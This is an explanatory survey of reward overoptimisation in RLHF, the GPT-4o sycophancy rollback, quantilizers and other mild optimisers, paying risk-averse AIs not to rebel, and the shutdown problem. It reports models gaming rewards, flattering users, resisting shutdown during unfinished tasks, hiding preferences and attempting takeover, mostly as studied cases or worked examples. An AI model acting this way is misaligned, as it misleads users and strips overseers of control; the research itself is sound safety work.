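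The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. This is compatible with the earlier result about policy size, because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model, and small reward models fail sooner under optimisation. IPO's good performance also supports Azar and colleagues' case against DPO's loss.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) suggest why direct alignment algorithms often deteriorate more than methods that sample new replies during training. The loss in DPO and IPO contains a term that works like a KL penalty, but only while the policy stays close to the reference model. The training pairs all come from the reference model, so once the policy has moved away, the term can push probability towards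 text that no labeller has seen. They give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write, and cap the weights to keep training stable. This helped most when the penalty was weak.

### How a rare bad answer takes over

Gans gives an example with three possible answers. Each answer has a true acceptability, $q$, and a spurious feature, $s$, that labellers rewarded. The learned reward is $r = 0.6q + 0.4s$.

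| Answer | Reference model | $q$ | $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward looks excellent on the reference model's answers. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and when two answers differ, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time. It misscores only the bad answer, which the model hardly ever gives.

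With $\lambda$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the formula for the target policy gives the following results as the penalty weakens.

| $\lambda$ | Good | Middling | Bad | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
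| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces middling answers with good ones. When the middling answers run out, training can raise the reward only by replacing good answers with bad ones. Below a $\lambda$ of about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the untrained one, although its reward has risen at every step. Even with $\lambda$ near its best value, the bad answer is three times as common as before training.

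This result depends on the bad answer's lead of 0.02 points. If the bad answer scored 0.60 instead, the good answer would win however weak the penalty. Large errors in the middle of a reward model's range can therefore be harmless, while a tiny error among the highest scores determines where training ends up.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

In that example, some penalty strength gives a good result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that there may be no such strength when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

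A policy can raise its average reward a lot by very rarely writing a worthless summary that gets an extremely high score. Suppose such a summary scores $t$ and the policy writes it with probability $10/t$. This adds 10 points to the average reward, whatever $t$ is. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model depends on how rarely that model writes such a summary. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference model's probability is $1/t^3$, with a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$.

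| Score $t$ | How often the policy writes it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains its 10 points with almost no penalty by relying on rarer and more extreme summaries. Nearly everything else it writes stays the same, so average quality barely changes. With the light tail, each extreme summary was originally so improbable that the penalty stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

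They then looked at the tails of two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence by over 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. So the catastrophe looks unlikely for these models, though no search can cover every possible text. The theorem also shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and a training run may never find the highly unusual summary that such a policy would need.

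This leaves a puzzle, because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and light-tailed, independent errors should have prevented that. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad summaries exactly but be noisy about mediocre ones. It has no overall bias, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the very highest scores go to mediocre summaries that got lucky, so selecting harder stops improving quality. Measuring the tails is therefore a useful check for one kind of failure, and passing it is no guarantee against the more common kind. (A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic version, at the price of hiding real differences between extreme outcomes.)

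### Fresh comparisons between rounds

If a proxy goes wrong on replies it has not seen, developers can collect comparisons of the new replies and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for $k$ such rounds. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This curve peaks $k$ times as high as the curve for a single round, so four rounds should bring four times the gain, which seems implausibly large.

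*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of RLHF, each adding comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model 7 billion. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every set-up. The assumption that each round is as productive as the last evidently fails, at least for small models like these.

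Fresh data still made a large difference. Past a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, worse than where it started, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the reference model kept positive scores. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample of fixed size.

The starting point of each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by going back to the reference model every time. When they continued from the previous policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new policies did better, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover. Training on a better reward does not automatically undo behaviour learned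 from a worse one, so developers should keep the earlier checkpoints.

### Judging a policy by its regret

Another option is to choose a policy that does tolerably well even if the reward is wrong. The standard version assumes the worst plausible reward and maximises the policy's score under it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They propose minimising worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between the policy's score and the best score any policy could have had under the same reward.

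Suppose a proxy gives summary A 1 point and summary B 0, and its errors on the two could total up to 2 points. The worst case for a policy's score is that the summary it writes most often is 2 points worse than the proxy rates it. The worst case for its regret is that one of the summaries is 2 points better than the proxy rates it and the policy writes it too rarely.

| Share of A | Worst-case score | Worst-case regret |
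|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | −1 | 1 |

Maximising the worst-case score leads to an even split, which ignores the proxy's higher score for A. Minimising regret leads to writing A 75% of the time, which hedges but still uses the proxy's ranking. If the possible error is below 1 point, both methods lead to always writing A.

In practice, Wang and colleagues add a bonus to GRPO for replies that score well on the proxy but that the policy still produces too rarely. The gold score peaked at 1.43 with their method, against 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-score approach. This is promising, but comparing peaks assumes that the developer knows when to stop training, and a developer without a gold model doesn't. The method also needs a figure for how wrong the reward could be. If that figure is far too large, the ideal policy spreads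 its probability evenly over all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A well-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

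The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a directional signal with no upper limit, since more approval always counts as better. Users sometimes approve of a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

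The case is harder to interpret than the experiments because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. Neither of its two accounts describes a training run that isolates the effect of the ratings. The company also changed the mix of rewards rather than training longer on the same mix. But the result resembles the three-answer example, because a signal that was useful in moderation made the model behave badly once the restraint on it weakened.

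OpenAI did not notice the problem before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. That response included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had gone into the reward, so it was a poor check on them. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

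### Warning signs

Developers of real assistants have no gold reward, so they have to rely on several partial checks.

| What to check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human comparisons of new and old checkpoints | The new one stops winning while its reward still rises | Faults that labellers like, and very rare bad replies |
| KL divergence from the reference model | It passes the level where earlier runs got worse | Rare extreme replies, which add almost nothing to it |
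| The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Accuracy drops on the current policy's replies | Errors on replies that were rare when people labelled the pairs |
| The highest rewards as well as the average | A few replies score far above the rest | Replies too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Length, flattery and formatting | They increase along with the reward | Any feature that nobody thought to track |
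| Ratings from users | Users prefer the old version | Faults that users enjoy |
| Open-ended testing by experts | The model feels wrong in use | Problems the testers aren't looking for |

For direct methods, training statistics are nearly useless for detecting over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, summary quality had no clear relation to either the loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward.

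Average scores also leave out a lot. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two moved apart again at high KL divergence, which the averages did not show. Even a full distribution can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. If a policy writes a disastrous reply once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 2,000 replies has only an 18% chance of including one.

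Surface features are easy to monitor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones as excessive length, agreement with the user, inflated politeness and showy formatting. Correcting for one of them is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, their models still overoptimised.

The summariser's developer would probably learn most by saving a checkpoint at regular intervals and having people who did not label the training data compare its summaries with those from the previous checkpoint. If they stop preferring the newer summaries, the developer can go back one checkpoint, collect comparisons of the latest summaries and retrain the reward model before continuing.

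## Building systems that stop at good enough

Going back to an earlier checkpoint repairs the damage after optimization has gone too far. Mild optimization is meant to prevent that damage by limiting either how hard a system searches for better options or how much it gains from finding them.

The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people rarely have the time or knowledge to compare every option. Instead they satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level, look at options one after another, and take the first that reaches it. A summariser built this way would write summaries until one passed its test, then return it.

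### Armstrong's objection

AI researchers often use a looser definition, in which a satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong objected that such a satisficer has no reason not to turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose it needs a 90% chance of producing a passing summary. Writing one and checking it twice gives 95%, and rewriting itself to maximise that chance gives 99.99%. Both plans meet the threshold, so the satisficer has no reason to prefer the first.

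The objection assumes that the system can rewrite itself or build another system, which a program that only outputs short texts cannot do. It also assumes that the utility leaves out the harm a maximiser would cause, since counting that harm might push the plan to create one below the threshold. Finally, it assumes that the rule for choosing among acceptable plans has a real chance of selecting that plan. Simon's version may not, because a search that begins with ordinary plans stops at the first one that passes. But if the designer raises the threshold to 99.9%, checking twice no longer passes, and the search continues until it reaches the plan to create a maximiser.

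So a threshold alone gives little protection, though Armstrong's argument doesn't show that every satisficer would take the dangerous option. The risk depends largely on which acceptable plan the system picks.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Jessica Taylor worked, presents her quantilizer as a way to make satisficing precise. The designer needs a base distribution they trust, such as the probabilities with which a person would take each action. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws an action at random from that fraction. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

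Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that remain had a total probability of $q$, which has to grow to 1, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. (An action on the boundary keeps only part of its share.) All others drop to zero. Therefore $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

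$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the reference model's. If the reference model's summaries do $2 of damage on average, the quantilizer's do at most $200 on average. If the reference model writes a disastrous reply once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer will write it at most once in 100.

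The proof makes no assumption about the utility function, so the limit holds however badly the designer specified the goal. The limit also gives a partial answer to Armstrong. If a person who was asked to write a summary would build a maximiser once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do so at most once in ten million.

The quantilizer's limit applies to each reply, whereas a KL penalty depends on an average over everything the policy writes. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could therefore make a worthless summary ten million times more probable at a KL divergence of only 0.15.

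Best-of-n sampling comes close to quantilizing. It can only return one of its $n$ samples, so any reply is at most $n$ times as probable as under the reference model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same 100-fold limit on harm as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. If there are no ties, its choice beats 99.0% of the reference model's replies on average, against 99.5% for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit gets a higher expected utility than the quantilizer, but a developer who can already sample and score replies loses little by using best-of-n.

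### How the guarantee can fail

Repeated use is the most serious problem. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and at each step a person would take the harmful action 1% of the time. The person would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If the harmful action has the highest expected utility at every step, a system that quantilizes each step with $q = 0.01$ causes the disaster every time. Quantilizing makes the harmful action 100 times as likely at each step, so the disaster becomes $100^3$, or a million, times as likely.

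Quantilizing whole plans would restore the limit, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the length of the task. A designer could instead use a larger $q$ at each step. To keep the overall factor at 100 over ten steps, $q$ has to be about 0.63, so the system would barely optimise, choosing at random from the best 63% of actions at each step.

The base distribution can also be poor. If 1% of human trading plans involve fraud and those are the most profitable, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ always picks a fraudulent plan without violating its guarantee.

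The same limit applies to success. If one human plan in a million would solve a problem, this quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it. Lowering $q$ raises that maximum chance but also allows more harm.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out a less obvious weakness: the proof requires harm to be nonnegative. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half a hidden harm of 100. The base distribution does no harm on average, but a quantilizer might choose only harmful actions. A weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits are limited, but if they aren't, only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited instead, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

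Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward and human demonstrations. One task rewarded leaning forward, although the aim was to hop forward without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments show that quantilizing is better than maximising a bad reward, which isn't a high standard, but leave it unclear how often it improves on copying people.

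### Aiming for an expected total

An aspiration-based agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target or fall within a target range. A satisficer with a threshold of three apples accepts six, but an agent with a target of exactly three misses it by getting six. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig works on, has developed algorithms for aspiration-based agents.

In one of its examples, an agent at home wants apples. It can stay there, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples. Before acting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples each action can lead to.

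| Action at home | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the target is 3 apples and the agent takes public transport, which gives an expected total between 2 and 4. The target is halfway along that range. If the agent reaches the market in time, it can get between 3 and 6 apples, so it sets its new target halfway along the new range, at 4.5. If it arrives too late, its total is 0. The expected total is still $\frac{2}{3} \times 4.5 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0 = 3$.

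At the market, the agent needs one action that falls short of its target and one that overshoots. If $E$ is the target and the two actions lead to totals of $E_-$ and $E_+$, it takes the larger one with probability

$$p = \frac{E - E_-}{E_+ - E_-} = \frac{4.5 - 3}{6 - 3} = \frac{1}{2}$$

so it tosses a coin between one pack and two. SatisfIA proves that repeating this step gives exactly the right expected total, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct and the original target was within reach.

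An average of 3 is a weak requirement, though, because the agent could also meet it by tossing a coin at the start between the plan that yields the most apples and the plan that yields the fewest. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that is told to restore the Earth's average temperature and picks at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Safety therefore has to come from how the agent chooses its two candidate actions. Many policies usually meet a target, while only one or a few maximise a quantity, so the agent can prefer actions with less variable results or smaller side effects.

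*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. A user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The algorithm first picks an action using any safety rule the designer chooses. It then mixes in other actions that pull the expected totals back towards the target, and gives the first action as much probability as the target allows. Preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves in the world model, so the agent never has to search through all policies.

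### Set points

A thermostat also aims for a value, but it penalises every departure from it. A reward for holding a quantity $x$ at a set point $x^*$ might be $-(x - x^*)^2$. On average, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-x^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-x^*\big)^2 + \text{Var}(x)$$

The first term is zero for any plan with the right average. The second term is the variance, which the basic aspiration does not take into account. Three ways of getting an average of three apples show the difference.

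| Plan | Possible totals | Average | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between the largest and smallest totals | 0 or 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Take public transport, then toss a coin | 0, 3 or 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Walk and buy one pack | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The set point rules out wild gambles, but a system that maximises this reward can still gain by reducing its error from 0.01 to 0.001. Accepting any value within a tolerance band removes that incentive, but the system still has a reason to keep raising the probability that it stays within the band.

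An aspiration can address this by targeting a particular probability of reaching an acceptable end state, an option noted in SatisfIA. If the target probability of painting a car pink is between 95% and 99%, a plan with a 99.99% chance of success misses it, so extra safeguards bring no benefit. This is the most direct answer to the problem of unlimited effort, but the system's probabilities must be accurate.

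Dima and colleagues assume that the agent knows its environment completely and can never return to an earlier state. SatisfIA assumes that people write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from whatever the system learns. That rules out a single trained network, so the method's guarantees don't apply to today's language models. The closest design with such a network is the decision transformer, which takes a desired total reward as input and predicts actions that should lead to it.

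### Rewards that level off

For language models, researchers have mostly kept the usual training methods and limited the reward. In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues studied a dialogue model trained on two reward models at once. Raising either score helped only up to a point, which depended on the other score. They treated these points as thresholds and had the training process adjust the weight on each reward to keep its score from overshooting. This effectively adds a target to a directional signal. The drawback is that finding the thresholds requires a separate, better measure of quality, although the researchers also devised a way to search for them during a single training run.

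A reward can also level off gradually. In 2024, Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed comparing each reply's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer and training on $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. In 2025, Jiayi Fu and colleagues proposed training on $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ itself, which under the Bradley-Terry formula is the chance that a person prefers the reply to the reference answer.

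| $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ | Log version | Version without the log |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

Both versions give little extra reward for going from 2 to 4 points above the reference. The log version penalises a reply far below the reference almost as heavily as the raw score does, while the other version also flattens out for replies far below it.

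Levelling off the reward greatly changes the target of KL-penalised training. At a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, 2 extra points of raw reward multiply a reply's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. With either levelling-off formula, a rise from 2 to 4 points above the reference multiplies the odds by about 3. A quirk that inflates the score of an already good reply therefore does much less damage.

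Wang's log version also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one reply is 4 points above the reference on helpfulness and 4 below on harmlessness, while another matches the reference on both. Their raw totals are equal, but the log version gives the first −4.04 and the second −1.39, so great helpfulness no longer makes up for harm.

Fu and colleagues tested their version on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model compares replies, its win rate was at least 5 percentage points above those of competing methods. It also resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data. These results support levelling off, but they come from fairly small models and an automated judge.

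The benefit depends on the training algorithm. GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group of replies, so a reward that only levels off keeps pushing the model even when every reply is excellent. A hard cap stops this by giving all the excellent replies exactly the same reward.

Developers can also apply a threshold when the model answers, without further training. SITAlign, which Mohamad Chehade and colleagues introduced in 2025, maximises one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. In a test with a threshold for harmlessness, it did 22.3% better on helpfulness than the best earlier method for balancing several rewards, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its replies at least as good. SITAlign satisfices only on harmlessness and still maximises helpfulness, so it can still overoptimize a flawed helpfulness reward.

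In each of these designs, someone has to choose the threshold for good enough. If the reference answer is weak, the reward levels off while replies could still improve a lot, but if it is very strong, the reward hardly levels off over the range of replies the model writes.

### Preferences that a small payment can satisfy

A capped reward doesn't guarantee that the trained system's own wants have a limit. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training for such a limit directly. Developers would try to make AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, whatever else the AIs turn out to value. The ideal is the utility function

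$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. Utility always rises with wealth but never reaches 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the first $100 provides 63% of all the utility there is to have.

This could make a misaligned AI cheap to buy off. Suppose it thinks that rebelling would win it almost unlimited wealth with probability $p$ and leave it with nothing otherwise. It also thinks that people would honour an offer of $x$ dollars for cooperating with probability $t$. Rebelling has an expected utility of about $p$, so the AI cooperates if

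$$t\,(1 - e^{-\alpha x}) > p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x > \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{t}{t-p}$$

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Smallest whole-dollar offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 95% | 90% | None is enough |

In the third case, a risk-neutral AI would want 98% of whatever it could win by rebelling. Forethought calculates that $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, and recommends paying far more than the minimum to allow for error. An AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.000001 would need 10,000 times as much, or $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very capable labour.

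Unlike quantilizers, this approach still works when choices are repeated. With this utility function, the guaranteed amount that an AI considers as good as two independent gambles together equals the sum of the amounts it considers as good as each gamble alone. An AI that rejects a gamble once therefore also rejects a hundred independent copies of it.

Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. An AI with risk aversion $\alpha = 0.01$ prefers a 51% chance of getting $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it prefers to steal the $10.

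The main limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that no offer works when an AI is surer of winning than of being paid. Critics add that risk aversion might prevent the failed rebellions that would otherwise warn people, leaving only successful ones. Forethought replies that an AI could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would warn people without the damage. That is reasonable if people believe the AI, but governments may take an actual takeover attempt more seriously than a paid confession in a laboratory.

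Risk-averse AIs may also care too much about avoiding catastrophes. An AI that values human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it slightly raises the chance of disaster. Forethought acknowledges this problem and advises against combining risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare. Payment is a poor incentive for work that people cannot check, such as much of safety research, because a bad result may earn as much as a good one. Forethought suggests delaying payment until people can judge the work, or auditing samples of it.

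### Can training produce such preferences?

Today's leading models are already somewhat risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. This share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Forethought wants risk aversion to rise with the stakes, but by far more than this. Even an AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.000001 would swap a 50% chance of $10 million for about $693,000, giving up 86% of the gamble's average value.

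Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a description in the prompt of one copy of each model and used that copy to teach another copy that had no description. The training used open-ended situations and left out the test's format, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities.

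The average trained Gemma model nearly matched its teacher, while Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the form of the decisions, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen students made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the menus. The 90% and 95% figures come from the best of twelve descriptions. On Gemma, the models trained on menus did as well as the students or better. The method can therefore produce a preference that survives a change of format, but it doesn't do so reliably.

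The training also had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate reward, and the largest Gemma model turned down favourable gambles whenever the choice was close. The models' general knowledge barely changed.

These tests asked models what they would do with imaginary money. An AI with a real chance of taking control would face a choice unlike anything in its training, and one that developers can't safely rehearse. Forethought argues that risk aversion is more likely than most goals to carry over to such a choice, because it is simple to describe, easy to reward accurately and useful even in a rough form. It suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, which is a sensible check, though $100,000 is still a far smaller prize than control of the world.

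A related 2026 proposal is to satisfy a system's existing unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. If an AI mostly wants a high score from its grader, developers could promise it 98% of the maximum on every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining them, and keep the last 2% as a bonus for good work. The AI could then gain at most 2% by rebelling and might lose 98%, so it would have to be more than 98% sure of success for rebelling to be worthwhile. With less reason to chase the score, it might also stop cheating on tasks that people find hard to check.

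The proposal depends on knowing what the AI wants, and an AI may hide its preferences if it expects developers to train them away. A system with most of its reward guaranteed might also try less hard. The worst case is an AI that also has a more ambitious goal, because once the easily satisfied preference is met, that goal could determine its behaviour.

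## Keeping the system willing to be shut down and corrected

Paying an AI to cooperate works only while it expects the payment to beat what it could win by rebelling. Other researchers try to build systems that have no reason to resist correction. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called such systems corrigible and gave four conditions, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates. A corrigible system:

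- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves

Most of the formal work concerns turning the system off.

### Why both kinds of objective can oppose shutdown

Suppose an assistant has until tomorrow to finish a report, and there is a 30% chance that its manager will switch it off tonight. Under an end-state objective, a finished report is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If the assistant leaves the switch alone, it has a 70% chance of success. Disabling the switch takes time and leaves a 5% chance of missing the deadline, but it still raises the chance of success to 95%.

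A directional objective has the same effect. If more summaries are always better and the assistant writes ten a day, leaving the switch alone gives an expected total of 17 over the two days. If the assistant disables the switch, it writes one fewer summary today but reaches a total of 19. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so both objectives give the assistant a reason to avoid being shut down, even though neither includes survival as a goal.

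End-state objectives have a small advantage, because an assistant that is certain it has finished loses nothing by shutting down, while one with a directional objective always has another summary to write. But an assistant that keeps looking for more certainty never becomes certain enough to stop. A designer can also make shutdown the end state. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals for an agent that wants to shut down and does useful work to achieve that. The risk is that it finds a quicker way to make people switch it off, such as misbehaving.

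In tests that Thorstad reviews, some models resisted shutdown during unfinished tasks, and clearer instructions reduced the resistance.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that a satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough, would be willing to be shut down. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders. The table compares a maximiser with a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5.

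| Value of death | Number of orders | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% |

Both averages are 67% because two of the three outcomes require survival. If the player could reach 99 outcomes by going right, both would be 99%.

Turner and Tadepalli's general result covers decision rules they call retargetable. For such a rule, every arrangement of values that makes it choose the smaller set of outcomes has $n$ rearrangements that would each make it choose the larger set, and different starting arrangements never lead to the same rearrangement. At least $n$ times as many arrangements therefore make the rule choose the larger set as make it choose the smaller one. Many satisficing rules meet this condition, as do maximisers and even purely random choice.

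Not every satisficer does, though. One that considers death first and accepts it if it is worth at least 5 dies in four of the six orderings. A designer who controls the search order can therefore make a satisficer more willing to shut down, as long as shutdown meets its standard.

The result also counts every rearrangement of an agent's values as a possible goal, regardless of which goals training tends to produce. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier version of the argument for this reason. We can't reliably predict what an agent will do with its actual values from what it would do under most rearrangements of them.

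In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include training in the argument. Their agent has learned a goal that fits its training and faces a choice about shutdown in a completely new situation. They assume that all goals consistent with its training are equally likely. If the agent can keep returning to $n$ states and cares enough about later rewards, at least $\frac{n}{n+1}$ of those goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

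Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. This seems right for today's models, which apply what they learned to new cases. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem therefore better supports the claim that training rewards alone don't rule out resistance than the claim that resistance is likely.

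### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Elliott Thornley, who also co-wrote the proposal for risk-averse AIs, took a different route in 2024. He considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make a press more likely. As Thorstad sets out the theorem, it has six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
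- Its preferences are transitive.
- It never prefers a lower chance of the better of two outcomes.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between outcomes that it finds equally good.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

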